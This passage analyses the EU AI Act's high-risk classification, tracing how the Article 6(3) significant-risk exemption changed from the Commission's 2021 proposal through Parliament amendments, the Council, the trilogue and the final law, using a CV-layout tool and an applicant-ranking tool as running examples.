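The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, complained that the Parliament's longer list abandoned the risk-based approach. But a longer list can still be based on risk if lawmakers found more dangerous uses. For example, a system that prices someone out of health insurance can hurt them at least as much as one that refuses them a loan, and loans were on the list from the start.

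The CCIA had a better case against the entry on social media recommender systems. The entry applied only to the largest platforms, so the same software could have been high-risk on one platform and unregulated on a smaller one. A platform's size affects how many people a system can harm, but it is a poor indicator of how the system is used. The final Act left recommender systems out of Annex III.

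Other members thought the list was too short. According to Parltrack, Kateřina Konečná proposed in the transport committee in May 2022 to cover AI systems that create foreseeable high risks when combined. The final Act has no such category. Two programs that are harmless on their own can interact badly, but it is hard to see which provider would have had to carry out the assessment.

Three Swedish members of Clune's own EPP group, Jörgen Warborn, Arba Kokalari and Tomas Tobé, pushed in the other direction. They proposed an amendment to delete Article 7, which would have left the Commission unable to add anything to Annex III without new legislation. Clune did not sign it.

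## The filter for systems that pose no significant risk

Members argued over which uses belonged in Annex III, and they also had to decide whether every system within a listed use should be high-risk. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, all such systems were high-risk, however minor their tasks.

A software company might sell recruiters two tools, one that converts CVs into a standard layout and another that scores and ranks applicants. The proposal listed AI systems intended for recruitment as high-risk, so both tools would have needed the same kinds of testing, documentation and conformity assessment.

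That result conflicted with the proposal's recital 27, under which high-risk status should be limited to systems with a significant harmful impact on people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 6 contained no test of impact, so classification depended entirely on the list. Lawmakers added a general exemption, the significant-risk filter, rather than narrowing each entry. The filter went through several versions before it became law.

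### The amendment Clune signed

In June 2022 Clune, Voss and Maydell proposed their own filter. A system used for a listed purpose would be high-risk only if it "will make a final decision that puts significantly at risk" people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023) includes all three names, and Parltrack has the proposal's wording.

This amendment set two conditions for high-risk status. The one about significant risk is close to what later became law, but the one about final decisions is much more generous to companies, because a lot of software in sensitive areas makes no final decisions, at least on paper. If the ranking tool sorts 400 applicants and a manager interviews people from the top 20, the manager makes the final decision. The tool would therefore probably not have counted as high-risk, even though nobody ever looked at applicant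 number 300. Only a tool that rejected people by itself would clearly have met the condition about final decisions.

The same goes for a bank clerk who approves whatever loans the credit score suggests. People often defer to a computer's recommendation, and a test based on who formally makes the decision doesn't account for this. The Act's rules on human oversight include a warning about this tendency, under the name automation bias.

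The three members' other amendment to this part of Article 6 would have required providers assessing whether their own systems put people at risk to consider the factors that the Commission weighs when it adds uses to Annex III, such as how easily people can reverse the outcome. The three also wanted those factors to distinguish advice from decisions, so the maker of an advisory tool could have relied on that distinction twice. Neither amendment to Article 6 required the provider to notify an authority of its conclusion.

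Voss proposed two more ways to lighten the rules, though it is unconfirmed whether Clune signed them. One would have exempted high-risk systems from some or all of the main requirements if fail-safes or "appropriate operational countermeasures" dealt with the risks. The other would have required a risk management system only for high-risk systems that posed a risk of harm. Both ideas are somewhat circular, because a provider learns whether its system is dangerous, and whether the safeguards work, largely by doing the risk management and testing that these amendments would have let it skip. Neither amendment is in the final Act.

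### The Council's test and the Parliament's test

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position in December 2022. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) prints it beside the Commission's and the Parliament's texts. The Council kept high-risk status as the default for listed systems, exempting a system only if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision or action and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk.

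Under a recital, document management and translation for informational purposes were examples of accessory output, but profiling people would not normally qualify. The Commission would have had a year after the law took effect to specify in binding rules what counted as accessory.

The Council's test is based on how much the output matters to the decision, which is a better criterion than who makes the decision. A ranking of applicants is central to choosing whom to interview, even if a person formally makes the choice.

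Under the text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, a listed system would no longer be high-risk by default. It would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. For critical infrastructure, harm to the environment would also count. The Parliament defined a significant risk by combining its severity, intensity, probability and duration with its ability to affect one person, many people or a particular group.

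A recital explained how these factors could be traded off. A severe harm might count even if it was unlikely, and so might a mild harm that was likely to affect a group over a long time. A ranking tool that slightly marked down older applicants would be an example of the second. The bias might not be noticeable in any one rejection, but it could keep thousands of people out of work for longer.

The definition is sensible, but it sets no thresholds, and a small company would struggle to estimate the probability and duration of harm to a fundamental right. The Parliament left that problem to guidelines from the Commission.

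It also added a check that the amendment Clune signed had lacked. A provider that thought its system posed no significant risk would have to explain why in a notice to the national authority, which could be as short as one page. If the system was meant for several member states, the notice would go to a new EU AI office instead. The authority would then have three months to object. The provider could start selling at once, but it could be fined if it had misclassified the system and sold it before the three months were up.

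### The trilogue redraft and the legal opinion

The trilogue negotiators turned the filter into a set of conditions based on what a system does. The Parliament's legal office criticised the exemptions in autumn 2023. According to Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act*, the leading members kept the filter anyway and revised the text around it.

The revised version exempted systems that had minimal influence on a decision, improved human work, detected patterns in decisions, or did preparatory tasks. Systems that profile people stayed high-risk. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that monitor products on sale, could review a provider's classification and impose fines if it was wrong. The Commission could adjust the conditions in some circumstances.

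Digital Watch reports that the lawyers had reservations but does not give their reasoning. One weakness of the approach is that a list of exempt tasks can fail to match the risk that systems pose. Software that only checks whether applicants have attached a certificate has a very narrow task, but if it misreads the file, a qualified person may be excluded. A more elaborate tool that does no more harm could be classified as high-risk because its task fits none of the conditions.

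The advantage of the list is that companies can apply it without estimating the likelihood of discrimination across Europe. A developer knows, for example, whether its product reformats documents. The added powers for authorities also help limit abuse of the filter, but they do less about vagueness, since authorities have to interpret "preparatory" just as providers do.

### The rule that became law

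Article 6(3) of the final Act restores the Council's default: a listed system is high-risk unless it qualifies for the exemption. It qualifies if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. That exemption applies when the system is intended to do at least one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents or finding duplicate applications;
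- improve the result of something a person has already finished, such as the style of a drafted letter;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions or departures from them, such as a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating or indexing the files.

The examples come from the Act's recitals. "Preparatory" is the loosest of the four conditions, because almost anything that happens before a decision prepares for it. For example, a company could say its ranking tool only prepares for interviews.

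That argument fails if the system profiles people, because a listed system that does so is always high-risk. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Scoring job applicants fits that definition well. The profiling rule is the strictest rule in the filter, and it probably protects people more than the careful wording of the four conditions does.

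Under Article 6(4), a provider that relies on the filter must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system, and give the documentation to the authorities on request. The final Act omits the notice and the three-month objection period that the Parliament had proposed. The Commission may add or change conditions if there is concrete and reliable evidence that systems posing no significant risk are still classified as high-risk. It must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to protect people. No change may lower the overall level of protection.

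### Two recruitment tools under each version

In this table, the layout tool only reformats CVs, and the ranking tool scores applicants while a manager makes the final choice.

| Version | When is a listed system high-risk? | Layout tool | Ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Always | High-risk | High-risk |
| Clune, Voss and Maydell, June 2022 | If it makes a final decision that puts people significantly at risk | Not high-risk | Probably not high-risk |
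| Council, December 2022 | Unless its output is purely accessory and so unlikely to lead to a significant risk | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| Parliament, June 2023 | If it poses a significant risk of harm | Not high-risk, but the provider notifies an authority | Almost certainly high-risk |
| Trilogue redraft, autumn 2023 | Unless it meets one of the conditions; always if it profiles people | Not high-risk | High-risk |
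| Final Act, 2024 | Unless it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions; always if it profiles people | Not high-risk, but the provider documents and registers it | High-risk |

The ranking tool would probably have escaped under only one version, the amendment that Clune signed.

If the company updated its layout tool to score how well each CV matched the job, the tool would start profiling people and lose the exemption. Software companies often add features like this, so a product's original classification can be wrong a year after launch.

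### What connects Clune to the filter

Clune's signature on the June 2022 amendment is the best evidence of her view on the filter. As a shadow rapporteur, she also helped negotiate the Parliament's position, which included the significant-risk test. She does not mention the filter in her known public statements on the Act.

Like the Parliament's text, the amendment made significant risk a condition of high-risk status and left the first judgement to the provider. But the Commission's recital had already referred to significant harmful impact, and the Council had written significant risk into its own exemption by the end of 2022. The most distinctive part of the amendment, the final-decision condition, was dropped. Digital Watch credits the redraft to leading members of the Parliament but doesn't name them.

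Clune therefore backed a filter a year before the Parliament adopted one, and hers was considerably looser. That is not enough to call her the author of the filter in the Act. It is unknown how hard she fought for the final-decision condition, or whether she treated it as something to trade away.

Her signature complicates the impression her speeches give. A year before she set out the high-risk requirements in plenary, she had signed a proposal for a test that would have exempted much recruitment and credit software from them.

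### Konečná's objection

Kateřina Konečná made the sharpest criticism of the Parliament's filter in the plenary debate of 13 June 2023, in a speech that the European Parliament record has in Czech. She argued that using AI to decide who gets access to education, to assess job applicants or to dismiss workers is always high-risk. She said precaution therefore required the law to classify these uses as high-risk automatically, which the committees' text no longer did. She said she could not support the bill without the amendments that she and her colleague Cornelia Ernst had tabled.

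Thierry Breton, speaking for the Commission, took the opposite view in the same debate. He listed high-risk classification among the new elements he welcomed in the Parliament's text, though he did not say why.

Konečná was right that the text made high-risk status depend on an assessment of each system, and that the company with most to gain from a low rating would make that assessment first. But her examples are less of a problem for the filter than she suggested. Software that assesses applicants or selects workers for dismissal can deprive people of their livelihoods, and a provider would find it hard to argue that the risk was insignificant. The filter was more useful for peripheral software like the layout tool, which falls within the recruitment entry but doesn't assess anyone.

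The final Act largely meets Konečná's objection. High-risk status is the default again, and the filter can hardly ever exempt software that assesses applicants, because such assessment nearly always involves profiling. But the Act still does not adopt her principle that a system's use alone should determine whether it is high-risk.

### Can providers judge their own systems?

A related worry is that companies will classify their products out of the rules, because the conditions are open to interpretation and no authority has to approve the provider's conclusion before the product goes on sale.

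Self-assessment is normal under the Act, even for most high-risk systems in Annex III. But a provider that accepts high-risk status must do the testing and paperwork, where a mistake may be discovered. A provider that wrongly uses the filter may never do that work.

The Act relies on later checks. If a market surveillance authority has good reason to think that a provider has misclassified a system, it must evaluate the system and can order the provider to comply. It can fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules. An honest mistake does not lead to a fine on that ground. This seems reasonable given how unclear some of the conditions are, but it also gives companies an incentive to present every mistake as honest.

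These checks depend on someone noticing the problem, and the register should help with that. As adopted in 2024, the Act required providers of exempted systems to state in each entry which condition they relied on and to summarise their reasons. A trade union or a rival company could look up a recruitment tool, compare the stated reason with what the tool does, and complain. This works less well for police and border systems, whose entries are in a non-public part of the register.

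The Parliament's version would have sent every claimed exemption to an authority. This may be less safe than it sounds, because authorities might have received thousands of one-page notices, most of them about harmless tools, with three months to find the bad ones. Investigating suspicious entries could achieve more if the authority is well staffed, but neither system would achieve much without enough staff.

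### Guidelines, registration and delay

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, with a list of practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission missed that date and published a draft later in the year. A list is probably the best way to clarify phrases like "narrow procedural task", since a provider can compare its product with the examples. The examples don't bind the courts, though, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the conditions mean.

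In November 2025, the Commission tried to make the filter easier to use by proposing, in the Digital Omnibus, to drop the duty to register exempted systems. Providers would still have documented their assessments, but outsiders would have had no way of knowing which systems had been exempted. Authorities could have asked for the documents only if they already knew about the system.

The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* reports that the Parliament gave final approval on 16 June, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, kept the registration duty.

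The same law postponed the rules for Annex III systems to December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how many providers will claim the exemption or how often they will claim it wrongly.
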